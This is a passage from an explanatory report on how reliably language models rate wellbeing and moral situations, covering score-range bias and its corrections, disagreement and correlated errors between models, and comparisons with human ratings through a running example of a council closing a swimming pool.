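Several repairs try to correct the model's probabilities before it gives a score. Fujinuma (2025), in *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, uses a smaller model from the same family, which is likely to favour the same numbers. Contrastive decoding subtracts some of the smaller model's preference from the larger model's:

$$\text{adjusted score for } y = \log p_{\text{large}}(y) - \lambda \log p_{\text{small}}(y)$$

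Suppose the large model gives 4 a probability of 0.5 and 5 a probability of 0.4, while the small model gives them 0.7 and 0.2. With λ at 0.5, the method divides each of the large model's probabilities by the square root of the small model's. This gives about 0.60 for 4 and 0.89 for 5, so the answer changes from 4 to 5. The method works only if the small model shares the large model's bias but little of its accuracy. When Fujinuma used a 7B model to correct a 14B model on the 1–5 range, the correlation with human ratings was 0.28, compared with 0.47 when the smaller model was a 3B.

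*Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn, 2026) measures which numbers a model favours by asking it for random numbers. An unbiased model choosing from 0 to 4 would give each number 20 percent of the time, so a model that gives 3 half the time favours 3. The paper uses these frequencies to correct the model's later ratings. At full strength, the correction multiplies the probability of a 3 by 0.2 / 0.5, or 0.4, multiplies the probability of each other number by its own ratio, and rescales the probabilities to sum to one. In the version shown below, the request for random numbers also includes the instructions for the rating task.

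The table shows correlations with human ratings before and after each repair. The studies used different kinds of correlation, so figures can be compared only within a row.

| Repair | Task and model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive decoding | Coherence of summaries, Qwen2.5 14B, average of four ranges | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| Random-number correction | Coherence of summaries, average of five models | 0.34 | 0.38 |
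| Random-number correction | Similarity of sentences, average of five models | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Random-number correction | Helpfulness of chatbot answers, average of five models | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Matching the spread of human scores | English–German translations, Llama 3 8B | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| Matching the spread of human scores | English–German translations, Mistral 7B | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Range of 1–100 instead of 0–9 | English–German translations, Gemma 7B | 0.08 | 0.14 |

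Almost all the benefit of contrastive decoding for Qwen came from the unusual ranges 2–6 and 3–7. On 1–5, the correlation rose only from 0.468 to 0.470, so using that range without contrastive decoding would have worked about as well. For Llama 3.1 8B, contrastive decoding lowered the correlation on two of the four ranges.

The largest gain in the table, for sentence similarity, also depends heavily on one model. Llama 3.1 8B's correlation rose from 0.07 to 0.47, while the average for the other four rose only from 0.75 to 0.78. Random-number correction reduced the average squared error on summaries for all five models, from 2.15 to 1.02 on average. This improvement is more relevant to anyone adding up scores, and correlations don't fully show it.

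In Sato and colleagues' experiments, changing the range of the rating scale helped some models, but no range was best for all of them. Llama did best on 0–9 when rating translations and on 1–5 when rating grammar corrections. Raising the temperature spread the scores out, but no model matched human ratings better than it did at its default temperature.

These repairs would be difficult to apply to wellbeing ratings. Contrastive decoding and random-number correction both need access to token probabilities. Random-number correction also treats each score as a single token, but "-4" often takes two, the minus sign and the digit. Most importantly, both studies used human ratings to choose the strength of the correction, and tuning one for wellbeing would require trustworthy wellbeing ratings.

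### What should carry over to wellbeing

Models are also likely to favour certain numbers when they rate wellbeing, because they do so even when asked to pick a number at random. The numbers will probably differ from those they favour when grading chatbot answers. Chatbot answers often deserve full marks, so a model that grades them may favour the top of the scale. Most everyday actions have small effects on most people, so a model that rates wellbeing might favour 0, or round numbers such as -5 and 5.

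Crowding could be worse in ratings of wellbeing because wellbeing, unlike the accuracy of a clock drawing, has no agreed maximum. A fixed limit can also hide real differences. If a year of severe pain gets the lowest possible score, -10, ten years of the same pain can't score any lower.

The size of these effects on wellbeing ratings is uncertain. Kim and colleagues found that changing the range moved 20 percent of scores by over 10 points in tasks that required judgment, compared with 12 percent in tasks with checkable answers. This suggests that wellbeing ratings, which require judgment, are relatively sensitive to the range. But ratings of moral scenarios in Li and colleagues' study were fairly stable, and Huang's acceptability ratings typically varied by the equivalent of 1.4 points on a scale from -10 to +10, close to the shifts found with a scale from -5 to 5. About one point per person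 is therefore a reasonable guess for the effect in good recent models.

### Anchoring the numbers

Describing what the points on a scale mean can make scores more consistent. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, GPT-5-mini was told to give the maximum to a perfect answer and the minimum to a completely wrong one. The share of scores more than 10 points from the 0–5 score then fell from 65 to 3 percent for maths problems, but only from 97 to 72 percent for open-ended requests. Describing the maximum seems to help most when the model can recognise an answer that deserves it, which is difficult for wellbeing.

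Describing every point on the scale doesn't solve the problem either. The clock-drawing prompt included these descriptions, and the models still avoided the ends of the scale. The scale used for the texts in the reversal study also had described points, and its direction still affected the ratings.

Describing points on the scale also doesn't ensure that the steps between them are equal. A prompt could define -4 as losing a favourite daily activity for a year and -8 as living with constant moderate pain for a year. This would make the scores easier to interpret, but someone would still have to show that the pain is twice as bad. Otherwise, the totals depend on which numbers the prompt's writer chose to assign to each description.

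A defined unit, such as the WELLBY, avoids some of these difficulties. The prompt could ask the model to rate Amina's life satisfaction from 0 to 10 with the pool open and with it closed, and to estimate how long the difference would last, instead of asking for a score from -10 to +10. If the answers were 7, 6.5 and one year, her loss would be 0.5 WELLBYs. The same yearly loss over ten years could count ten times as much. Surveys of people who had lost a similar facility could show whether the estimate was reasonable.

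None of the experiments above tested such a unit, so there is no direct evidence that it would make models' ratings more reliable. A model's preference for certain numbers could still affect the life-satisfaction scores. For example, if the model gave only whole numbers, it would have to rate Amina's loss as 0 or 1, and either would be off by half a point.

The clerk could compare the two methods in a small trial by asking the model to rate the same 20 actions on scales from -5 to 5, -10 to 10 and -100 to 100, then asking for each action's effect on life satisfaction and how long it lasts. Each prompt should be run several times. After the ratings are converted to a common scale, any differences between the three ranges that exceed the variation between repeated runs must come from the scale. The clerk could also double the duration of some losses while keeping their yearly severity the same.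 The estimated loss in WELLBYs should double, whereas a rating on a bare scale might move only from -4 to -5.

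## Disagreement between models

If the council clerk sends the swimming-pool prompt to two companies' models, the ratings may differ even though the wording, order and scale are the same. One model may give every action a lower score, spread its scores more widely, or rank the actions differently. Only a difference in ranking can change which action comes out best.

### Harshness, spread and ranking

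Suppose the council is choosing between running a minibus to the next town's pool, opening the library on Sundays and locking the park at dusk. All three actions affect the same residents. Model A rates the average effect on a resident as 4, 3 and -1, respectively. The table compares these ratings with those of three possible versions of model B.

| Model | Minibus | Library | Park | Average gap from A | Best action |
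|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3 | -1 | | Minibus |
| B, 2 points harsher | 2 | 1 | -3 | 2.0 | Minibus |
| B, scores doubled | 8 | 6 | -2 | 2.7 | Minibus |
| B, different ranking | 3 | 4 | -1 | 0.7 | Library |

Only the version of B with the smallest gap favours a different action. Its ratings correlate with A's at 0.93, so two models' ratings can be highly correlated and still favour different actions.

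The average squared gap between two models' ratings, *x* and *y*, splits exactly into three parts:

$$\overline{(x-y)^2} = (\bar{x}-\bar{y})^2 + (s_x-s_y)^2 + 2 s_x s_y (1-\rho)$$

The difference between the averages measures how much harsher one model's ratings are than the other's, and the difference between the standard deviations *s* measures how much more spread out they are. The last part depends on the correlation ρ and contains all other disagreement, including differences in ranking. Comparisons of models should report the parts separately, because the size of the total is not enough to judge whether the disagreement is harmless.

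Harshness and spread can still distort comparisons between scores from different sources. If the council assumes that doing nothing scores 0 and uses a model 5 points harsher than A, it would reject all three actions. The council can avoid this by having the model rate doing nothing as well.

Averaging creates another problem, because the model with the widest spread of ratings has the most influence. If a second model rates the minibus 3 and the library 4, averaging its ratings with A's gives a tie at 3.5. If the second model doubles its ratings to 6 and 8, its ranking stays the same, but the library now averages 5.5 and the minibus 5.

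### How far models differ on moral questions

In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) had six models rate how acceptable it is to harm one person directly for the sake of others. On a scale from 1 to 7, QwQ averaged 3.56 and GPT-4.1 averaged 2.66. The difference is 15 percent of the scale, or 3 points on a scale from -10 to +10. The averages for Llama 3.3, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 were too close to tell apart. These averages show that some models judge such harm more harshly than others, but not whether the models rank the dilemmas differently.

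*The Greatest Good Benchmark* (Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues, 2024) separated two parts of utilitarianism. Impartial beneficence is the view that people should help strangers as readily as those close to them, even when this requires personal sacrifice. Instrumental harm is the willingness to hurt some people for a greater good. Fifteen models from 2023 and 2024 rated their agreement with nine statements on a scale from 1 to 7.

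| | Lowest model | Highest model | Lay people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial beneficence | 3.13 (Claude 3 Opus) | 6.14 (Gemma 1.1 7B) | 3.65 |
| Instrumental harm | 1.53 (Gemini 1.5 Pro) | 3.72 (Yi 6B) | 3.31 |

Most models gave impartial help higher agreement ratings than lay people did, and gave harm lower ones. Their ratings also didn't match those of professional philosophers from any one moral school. The models differed from each other in more than how harshly they rated. For example, Gemini 1.0 Pro gave impartial help a higher rating than Claude 3 Opus did (5.82 compared with 3.13) but gave harm a lower one (1.65 compared with 2.97).

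The comparison with people is less certain than the reported significance levels suggest, because each model's average for impartial help comes from only five statements, each repeated 60 times. But ninety new statements gave similar results for the nine models that rated them. Marraffini and colleagues also discarded 5 of the 30 averages because the answers varied too much, using a cut-off they chose by eye.

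The widest comparison is *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2025), which asked 52 models whom a self-driving car should spare. It calculated how much each characteristic changed the chance of being spared, on a scale from -1 to 1. GPT-4 models scored above 0.9 for sparing larger groups, compared with about 0.6 for people. Two small Gemma 2 models scored -0.4, which means they favoured smaller groups. Claude 3 Opus favoured passengers over pedestrians (-0.4), Gemini 1.5 Pro strongly favoured pedestrians (0.7), and people were nearly neutral (0.1).

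A score near 1 means that a model nearly always makes the same choice, not that it rates the options as very different. The human score averages over many people who disagree, which brings it closer to zero. The Gemma result may not reflect a moral preference at all, because the study reused prompts from Takemoto's earlier work, and Oh and Demberg had found that models' answers to those prompts could depend on the position of the options.

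*The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (Seror, 2025) tested whether a model's answers fit any utility function, using 39 models in October 2024. The models answered five moral questions on a scale from 0 to 5, such as whether it is acceptable to risk harming a few people to save many. They then made 160 choices, each from a list of up to 100 possible sets of answers to all five questions. The lists forced trade-offs between the questions, and a model with stable preferences should not contradict itself across lists.

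Seven of the 39 models were more consistent than at least 95 percent of simulated random choosers. About two would pass by luck, so some of the consistency is probably real. No model was fully consistent, though the lists may sometimes have left out the answers it would have preferred. For the seven, Seror fitted the utility function

$$u(q) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{s} a_s (q_s - b_s)^2$$

where $q_s$ is the answer to question *s*, $b_s$ is the model's ideal answer and $a_s$ is the weight it gives to that question. The weights ranged from 0.14 to 0.25, where equal weights would be 0.20, and the ideal answers from 2.20 to 3.06, close to the midpoint of 2.5. Seror takes this as a sign of considerable uniformity but warns that the fit has limited validity for inconsistent models. Random choices would probably also average out near the midpoint, so noise may make the models look more alike than they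 are.

The fitted values could also be far from a model's direct answers. Llama 3.2 1B answered 0 to all five questions when it had a free choice, but its fitted ideal answers were between 2.2 and 2.8.

All four studies measure what models endorse or choose, not how much they think anyone gains or loses. Two models could agree that a donation would greatly help a stranger but disagree about whether anyone ought to make it. Wellbeing ratings might therefore differ less between models than these moral answers. But the moral answers differ in more than harshness, so correcting each model's average may not make the models' wellbeing ratings agree.

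### Why agreement is weak evidence

A film-rating study suggests that models' mistakes aren't independent, which would make agreement between models less reassuring. *Brain-Aligned Multimodal LLMs for Social and Emotional Understanding of Cartoon Movies* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared three small open models with people who watched three animated films. One group used a joystick to rate the emotional tone of each moment from -10 to +10, and another rated how strongly they perceived the characters' mental states.

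The models' ratings correlated with the average human ratings at 0.43 for emotional tone and 0.27 for mental states. Overall, the models agreed more with one another than with people, even though the method slightly favoured agreement with people, because Huang and colleagues chose the time delay that gave the highest correlation between each model and the human ratings.

The models received single frames without sound, so part of their agreement may come from lacking the same information. When the prompt included descriptions of earlier scenes, two of the three models generally matched people at least as well as before. A wellbeing prompt can also leave out relevant information. If it doesn't mention that Amina's only friends are the other morning swimmers, every model may underrate her loss by a similar amount.

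Models may also share errors because they learned from similar text. Seror suggests this may be why models give similar moral answers, and it could help explain why the fitted utilities in *Utility Engineering* converged as models became more capable.

For *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) had twenty models give numeric ratings of how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and rated a quarter of the pairs themselves. Measured against the human ratings, the errors of two models of average accuracy from different companies correlated at about 0.65, and the correlation was stronger for more accurate models. The figure may be too high, because a mistake in a human rating makes both models appear wrong in the same direction.

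Multiple-choice questions avoid much of that subjectivity. On one set with three wrong options per question, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance.

Models that disagree with an answer key are sometimes right. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined seven questions on which at least 36 of 37 models gave the same "wrong" answer, and attributed the agreement to flaws in the test. If several models disagree with a human wellbeing rating in the same way, the human rating is therefore worth checking too.

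### What a panel of models can gain

A panel is a group of models that rate the same actions, usually so that someone can average their scores. Let σ² be the variance of one model's error, and *r* the correlation between the errors of any two models. If these are the same throughout the panel, the average of *m* models has the error variance

$$\sigma^2\left[r + \frac{1-r}{m}\right]$$

Averaging reduces only the part of the error that the models don't share. If the correlation between the models' errors is *r* = 0.6, averaging five models leaves 0.6 + 0.4/5 = 0.68, or 68 percent, of a single model's error variance. If the errors were independent, 20 percent would remain. With *r* = 0.6, even averaging a hundred models would leave just over 60 percent.

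If one model's error has a standard deviation of 2 points, the error of a five-model average has a standard deviation of 1.65 points. Any constant shift that all the models share adds to this error.

A good model can therefore outperform a panel. In this example, a model with half the error variance of the other five would beat their average. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3 percent of legal questions correctly, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but the vote often missed the correct answer because models that were wrong tended to choose the same wrong option.

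Wellbeing ratings have no answer key like the one that showed which model was best on the legal questions. Using a panel of models at least keeps the clerk from relying entirely on an unusually bad one. Comparing the models can also reveal whether one tends to give harsher ratings or repeat certain numbers.

The models should give their ratings separately. Keshmirian and colleagues also had copies of the same model discuss each dilemma in pairs or threes and try to reach a consensus. In dilemmas about directly harming someone, the odds of a rating above any given point on the scale were about 80 percent higher than when a model answered alone. Ratings did not clearly change when the harm was indirect.

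In one discussion, two copies of a model considered a parent who must hand over one child to a murderous doctor or lose both. Their acceptability ratings rose from 2 to 6 as they praised and repeated each other's arguments. Models working alone answered only once, so the extra deliberation may explain some of the shift. But ratings given after a discussion are not independent, so agreement between them is even weaker evidence of accuracy.

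### Disagreement as a warning

When two models rate the same effect differently, at least one of them is wrong. If they rate an effect on Amina as -1 and -6, at least one rating is off by 2.5 points or more, whatever the true value is. Matching ratings don't rule out error, since both models could give -4 and be wrong.

Some differences between models' ratings arise only because one model scores more harshly or spreads its scores more widely than another. To find the other differences, a researcher can have every model rate the same list of actions, then subtract each model's average from its scores and divide by its standard deviation. The remaining gaps show which actions the models judge differently relative to the rest of the list. The adjusted scores are useful for finding disputed cases but not for adding up benefits, because the adjustment removes the original zero point and unit.

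The spread between models also understates how wrong they may be, because it doesn't include errors they share. The expected variance between models is only σ²(1 - *r*), which gives a standard deviation of about 1.3 points in the example with five models. Someone who assumed independent errors would divide this by the square root of five and report an uncertainty of 0.6 points for the average, when the correct figure is 1.65.

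No study seems to have directly tested whether disagreement between models predicts errors in wellbeing ratings. Still, the clerk can easily work out which action is best according to each model's ratings. If all five models favour the minibus, their disagreement about the size of the benefit doesn't affect the choice, although they may share an error that does. If three favour the minibus and two the library, the clerk should find the person the models disagree about most and check whether the prompt leaves out something important about them. If it doesn't, asking that person would be more useful than adding a sixth model.

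## Agreement with human ratings of described situations

Five models that all rate the minibus higher may share an error, so the clerk might compare their ratings with people's. The usual standard is the average rating that observers give to a described word, event or act. Most observers are volunteers recruited online who don't know anyone involved, but some tests use experts instead. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025), which uses the MACHIAVELLI benchmark of text-based games, takes experts' combined labels as its standard for "disutility", the extent to which a player's actions reduce other characters' wellbeing. Both kinds of rating are onlookers' opinions, and onlookers may be wrong about how the people affected feel.

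### Order, size and spread

A model can rank events in the same order as observers and still misjudge the size of their effects, and a utilitarian sum needs both to be right. A model can also match the average rating without reflecting how much observers disagree. If half of them rate an event -4 and half rate it +4, a model that always answers 0 does this. The spread of ratings doesn't enter a utilitarian sum, but a wide spread is a sign that the average depends on who did the rating.

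### Words, pictures and everyday events

Some of the best agreement between models and people is on valence, or how positive or negative something feels. Ogg and colleagues ran five models 20 times each on words and pictures that people had already rated. On one set of images, GPT-4o's average ratings correlated with people's at 0.89 for valence and 0.81 for arousal, or how stirring an image is. On every scale, answers varied less across the 20 runs than across people, even though the models were instructed to use the full range.

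Results were similar for words. Martínez, Molero and colleagues (2024), in *Using large language models to estimate features of multi-word expressions*, had GPT-4o rate the valence of 13,914 English words from 1 to 9. Its ratings correlated with three collections of human ratings at 0.87 to 0.93, about as strongly as those collections correlated with one another (0.86 to 0.92). The model may have seen some of the human ratings in training, since the largest collection dates from 2013.

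GPT-4o's valence ratings matched people's less well in size than in order. The two sets of ratings had very different distributions, and Martínez and colleagues suggest using the model's ranks instead of its raw scores for some purposes. Ranks would suit a psychologist choosing words for an experiment, but they can't be added up to find a total benefit.

The utilitarian part of ETHICS extends the comparison to short events. The model has to pick the more pleasant of two events, such as eating a sour apple and eating a capsule of laundry detergent. *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in Language Model Embeddings* tested how much of this ordering is present in a model's embeddings before training on the task. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and the OpenAI model that did best uses 1,536 numbers. The researchers found the direction along which the embeddings of the scenarios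 differed most, then compared the positions of the two scenarios in each pair along it.

Comparing scenarios along a single direction in the embeddings identified the more pleasant one in 73.9 percent of pairs, where guessing would get 50 percent. BERT-large, an older language model trained on the task's labelled examples, got 74.6 percent. The embedding method used labels only to learn which end of the direction was pleasant and to set the cutoff.

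Crowdworkers wrote the scenarios in order to rank them by pleasantness, so the scenarios probably differ mainly in pleasantness. This makes the result less surprising, and the paper acknowledges that the choice of scenarios helped. Accuracy reached 81.8 percent with 300 directions. The paper also cites 88 percent for GPT-4, which only answered prompts.

Newer models do well on harder items. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) chose 100 of the utilitarian items in which the better option wasn't obvious on practical grounds, and had three people judge each one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and ChatGPT 5.2 agreed with the majority on 91.9 percent of items, and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 87.9 percent. Gemma 12B, a small open model, agreed on 50.5 percent, no better than chance.

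Both tests over-represent clear cases, because ETHICS excludes sets of scenarios on which its raters strongly disagreed. Both also test only how a model orders the two scenarios in a pair, not the size of the difference between them.

When people and models judged an everyday act wrong, Machidon and colleagues also asked them to choose their reasons from ten principles, such as harm and promise-keeping. They measured the overlap between two raters by dividing the number of principles both chose by the number that at least one chose. The overlap averaged 0.35 between a person and a model, 0.42 between two people and 0.69 between two leading models. Machidon and colleagues conclude that models often reach the same verdict as people for different reasons. But people also often differ from one another in their reasons, so the high overlap between models is more striking.

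### Thirty scenarios with a changed meaning

In 2023, Danica Dillion and colleagues reported that GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios from psychology studies correlated with people's ratings at 0.95. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, suspected that the model did so well because similar sentences were common in its training text. If so, a model might agree with people because it recognises a familiar kind of sentence, without working out who is helped or hurt.

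They took 30 of the scenarios and wrote a second version of each, changing a few words, or in one case a single letter, to alter the meaning greatly. They had 374 Americans rate either the originals or the new versions from -4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). Four models rated both versions ten times each: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 70B and CENTAUR, a version of Llama trained on about ten million human answers from psychology experiments. The instructions warned both people and models that some of the behaviours would seem bizarre but were not errors.

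| Original act | Changed to | People's average | GPT-4o mini's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard "to shame him" | "to shave him" | -2.94 → 0.48 | -3.90 → -3.82 |
| Paying off debts before buying things for oneself | before buying food for one's children | 2.56 → -0.32 | 3.70 → 3.81 |
| Taking a shortcut in a marathon in order to win | running on the course in order to win | -2.51 → 1.22 | -3.80 → -3.90 |
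| Campaigning to free wrongfully convicted prisoners | rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 → -1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats | rats | -2.78 → 1.24 | -3.96 → -1.59 |
| Closing a lift door on an elderly neighbour | on an elderly mosquito | -2.36 → 1.22 | -3.47 → -3.28 |

Across all 30 scenarios, the human average ratings changed by 2.20 points and GPT-4o mini's by 0.42. CENTAUR's ratings changed the most of any model's, by 1.25 points, but often on different scenarios from people's. The human average changed sign in eight scenarios, and GPT-4o mini's in none. The models' correlations with people were 0.97 to 0.99 on the original scenarios, but fell on the new versions to 0.46 for GPT-3.5, 0.53 for GPT-4o mini, 0.61 for CENTAUR and 0.64 for Llama.

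This kind of failure would be serious in a wellbeing rating. If a parent pays off debts before buying food, the children may go hungry, and a model that rates the sentence like any other story about thrift will miss the harm. But some of the changes matter less for wellbeing than for ethics. A prisoner gains freedom by being released whether the conviction was right or wrong, so it could be correct to rate the prisoner's own benefit the same in both cases.

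### How little a correlation of 0.99 requires

The original scenarios were also an easy test. Sixteen of the 30 acts were plainly good, with human averages between 2.4 and 3.4, and 14 were plainly bad, with averages between -2.0 and -3.5. Rating every good act +4 and every bad act -4 would give a correlation of 0.99 with these averages, the same as GPT-4o mini's.

Calculated from the published averages, the correlation between GPT-4o mini's ratings and people's was about 0.6 among the 14 bad acts and about -0.1, or no agreement, among the 16 good acts. The good acts were too few, and their human ratings too similar, to show that the model can't rank good acts. But the overall correlation of 0.99 isn't evidence that it can, because almost all of it comes from telling good acts from bad. When wellbeing ratings are tested against people's, the correlation should therefore be calculated separately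 for harms and for benefits.

GPT-4o mini's ratings were also more extreme than people's, by about 0.9 points on average, which would be 2.2 points on a scale from -10 to +10. It rated the good acts 3.7 on average, compared with 3.0 from people, and the bad ones -3.9, compared with -2.7. This is a problem because when a model rates nearly everything close to the ends of the scale, its ratings no longer distinguish large effects from moderate ones.

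Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes how Matthew Grizzard and colleagues compared ratings by two OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 and GPT-4o, with the average ratings of 940 people on 60 moral, immoral and neutral situations. The models' ratings correlated highly with people's but differed clearly from them in 52 of the 60 situations. The models rated immoral situations as worse than people did, and moral and neutral ones as better.

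One model used only nine different scores for the 60 situations and the other model used 16, while the human averages took 57 different values. Comparing the models with the human averages is a little unfair, since an average over hundreds of people can take many more values than a single rating. Still, the model that used nine scores gave many situations the same score, including some that people rate quite differently.

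### The reply from Dillion's team

Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*, objected that many of the reworded scenarios made no sense, such as one in which a person "rescued a tree from an injured kitten". If people can't tell what happened in a scenario, their average rating is a poor standard for judging any rater.

The objection is fair for the kitten and the mosquito. People also gave an average rating of -1.87 to leaving children alone in a car for two seconds, which suggests that some misread the sentence or objected on principle. But the descriptions of the marathon, the rats and the unfed children are clear, and GPT-4o mini got those wrong too.

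Dillion and colleagues then took 72 of the original scenarios and wrote a new version of each, varying how much the act helped or harmed, how vulnerable the person affected was and whether the act was intentional. A sample of 727 people, representative of the United States by age, gender and ethnicity, provided the human ratings. Ratings from GPT-5, GPT-4o mini, GPT-3.5 and Qwen3 32B correlated with the human ratings at 0.97 to 0.98 on the original scenarios and 0.89 to 0.95 on the new ones.

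These results are much better than Schröder and colleagues', and the use of newer models doesn't explain the gap. Both studies tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini, whose correlations on the altered scenarios rose from about 0.5 to at least 0.89. Differences between the scenarios must account for much of the improvement, although the prompts differed too.

The new test shows that agreement extends to scenarios a model is unlikely to have seen. It doesn't fully answer Schröder and colleagues, because the new versions changed the wording together with the meaning, so a model that relied on a sentence's general wording could still do well. A set of clear one-word reversals would settle the harder question of whether a recent model notices when one word reverses the meaning of a familiar sentence. For wellbeing ratings, the clerk could write some in a few minutes, for example by changing "Amina can't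 reach any other pool" to "Amina can reach any other pool".

The models' ratings still differed considerably in size from people's. GPT-5 had the highest overall correlation, at 0.97, but Qwen3's ratings were closer to people's, with a typical error of about 0.75 points compared with 1.0 for GPT-5. On a scale from -10 to +10, these errors would be 1.9 and 2.5 points. Noise in the human averages explains only a little of this error. When Dillion and colleagues split the raters into random halves, the two halves' averages differed by only 0.23 points.

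GPT-5's ratings were not clearly too high or too low overall. But the scenarios included both good and bad acts, so a model that rated good acts too high and bad acts too low could get the same result, because its errors would largely cancel in the average. Such a model would still overrate an action that brings only benefits.

### Harmful and harmless counselling

Unbalanced material can also make agreement look better than it is when the ratings are simple verdicts. In *MHSafeEval*, GPT-4o mini's verdicts on whether a counsellor's replies were harmful had high raw agreement with two experts' verdicts but low kappas. The published percentages imply these counts for the first expert, who gave a clear verdict on 91 dialogues:

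| | Expert: harmful | Expert: not harmful |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini: harmful | 75 | 5 |
| GPT-4o mini: not harmful | 7 | 4 |

The two agreed on 79 of the 91 dialogues, or 86.8 percent. Kappa compares this observed agreement (p_o) with the agreement expected by chance (p_e):

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

GPT-4o mini called 80 dialogues harmful and the expert called 82 harmful. They agreed on 86.8 percent of dialogues, but they would have agreed on about 80.4 percent if they had assigned the same numbers of verdicts at random. Kappa is therefore (0.868 - 0.804) / (1 - 0.804), or 0.33. A program that called every dialogue harmful would have agreed with the expert on 90 percent of dialogues, more than GPT-4o mini did, but its kappa would be zero.

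GPT-4o mini was poor at recognising harmless dialogues. It identified only four of the nine that the first expert considered harmless, and nine of the 23 that the second did. Because so few dialogues were harmless, kappa is uncertain, and the high raw agreement shows very little about whether the model can tell when no harm has occurred. A utilitarian calculation needs that ability because an action often leaves most people unaffected. If the model wrongly rates each of them as slightly harmed, the total can outweigh a real benefit to one person.

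When Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged the counsellors' replies again, it agreed with GPT-4o mini on 41 to 62 percent of them, depending on which model had played the counsellor. Two models that each called half the replies harmful at random would agree on 50 percent, so this result is a further reason to doubt the judgments.

### Contested and mixed cases

Models agree less with people about situations on which people disagree with each other. Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, collected 1,618 dilemmas from r/AmItheAsshole and commenters' verdicts on whether the poster had acted acceptably. GPT-4o mini rewrote each post to remove signs of its origin, and the researchers kept only those it no longer recognised as coming from the forum. They then asked ten models about each dilemma as many times as there were human verdicts, and compared the share of "acceptable"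 verdicts from the models with the share from people.

For the best single models, the two shares differed by 25 percentage points on average. The gap was small when nearly all commenters agreed, but reached about 34 points for GPT models when commenters were almost evenly split. Pooling all the models' answers reduced the average gap only to 22 points.

Part of this pattern results from how the gap is measured. A model that always gives the majority verdict will be 5 points off when 95 percent of people call an act acceptable, and 45 points off when 55 percent do. The growing gap shows that the models' answers understate human disagreement, but not that they match the minority view more often in close cases. The models did tend to give a single verdict in these cases, usually "acceptable".

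Asking a model the same question repeatedly may be a poor way to find out how much people disagree. Dillion and colleagues compared 500 repeated answers with prompts that asked directly for the spread of human ratings, for example the share of people who would choose each number. For GPT-5, asking for these shares was among the best methods, and repeated answers were consistently among the worst. The models also predicted fairly well which scenarios would divide people, but their stated confidence was a poor guide to how wrong their own ratings were. Asking how much people would disagree is therefore a better way to identify unreliable ratings than asking how sure the model is.

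Models also predicted average ratings less accurately on contested questions. Dillion and colleagues used 36 questions about family and gender roles from a survey in 32 countries, published after the models' training had ended. GPT-4.1's predicted averages correlated with the worldwide human averages at 0.68, and Llama 3.3 70B's at 0.52. For averages within each country, the correlations were 0.60 and 0.50. These questions don't divide into plainly good and plainly bad acts, so part of the drop from 0.97 reflects a harder test and not necessarily worse judgment. But many real decisions are more like these questions than like a choice between a plainly good act and a plainly bad one.

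The evidence therefore supports relying on good models to tell clearly good events from clearly bad ones, even when the descriptions are new. It gives much less support to their ranking of several moderate benefits, or to their reading of a familiar story with one decisive change. Direct scoring avoids some of the difficulty by rating each person separately. Closing the pool has mixed effects overall, but it is simply bad for Amina and simply good for Daniel. If Daniel also swam there every morning, the model would have to weigh a year without swimming against a year's wages to give him a single score. The high correlations above don't show that models weigh such things as people do, because they come from single words, images and acts that most people find either good or bad.

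## Agreement with the people whose wellbeing is at stake

Suppose a hundred onlookers rate how closing the local pool would affect Amina, and their average is -2. Amina might rate it -6, because swimming is the only thing that eases her back pain. Onlookers often don't know such facts, and even when they do, they may misjudge how the pain feels.

Whether a utilitarian needs Amina's report or the onlookers' average depends on what wellbeing is. If it is how a life feels, or how satisfied someone is with it, then Amina's report is direct evidence and the onlookers' average is a guess. Onlookers' ratings are more useful to a utilitarian who counts health or knowledge as good for people whether or not they enjoy it. Self-reports are the best available standard for experienced or self-reported wellbeing, though people's answers to a single question shift within weeks, and before the closure Amina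 can only forecast her own reaction.

### Predicting life satisfaction in 64 countries

*Simulating human well-being with large language models* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025) compared people's own ratings of their life satisfaction with estimates from four models (Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini). The researchers drew 1,000 respondents from each of 64 countries in the World Values Survey, which asks people about their lives and opinions, and gave the models a short profile of each person based on their answers. A profile might describe a woman in Brazil, aged 25 to 34, with a full-time job, good health and a score of 7 out of 10 for how free she feels.

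They also fitted two statistical models to 80 percent of the survey data and tested them on the rest. Ordinary least squares weights each survey answer to minimise the squared error. Lasso does the same but drops answers that add little. Both had an average error of 1.37 points, compared with 1.57 for GPT-4o mini and Llama and 1.80 for Gemma, which had the largest error.

Pataranutaporn and colleagues stress that a language model's error could be 31 percent larger than the statistical models' error. That figure is for Gemma, while the two best language models had errors 15 percent larger. The statistical models also had the advantage of being trained on about 51,000 people's real satisfaction scores, while the language models were given none.

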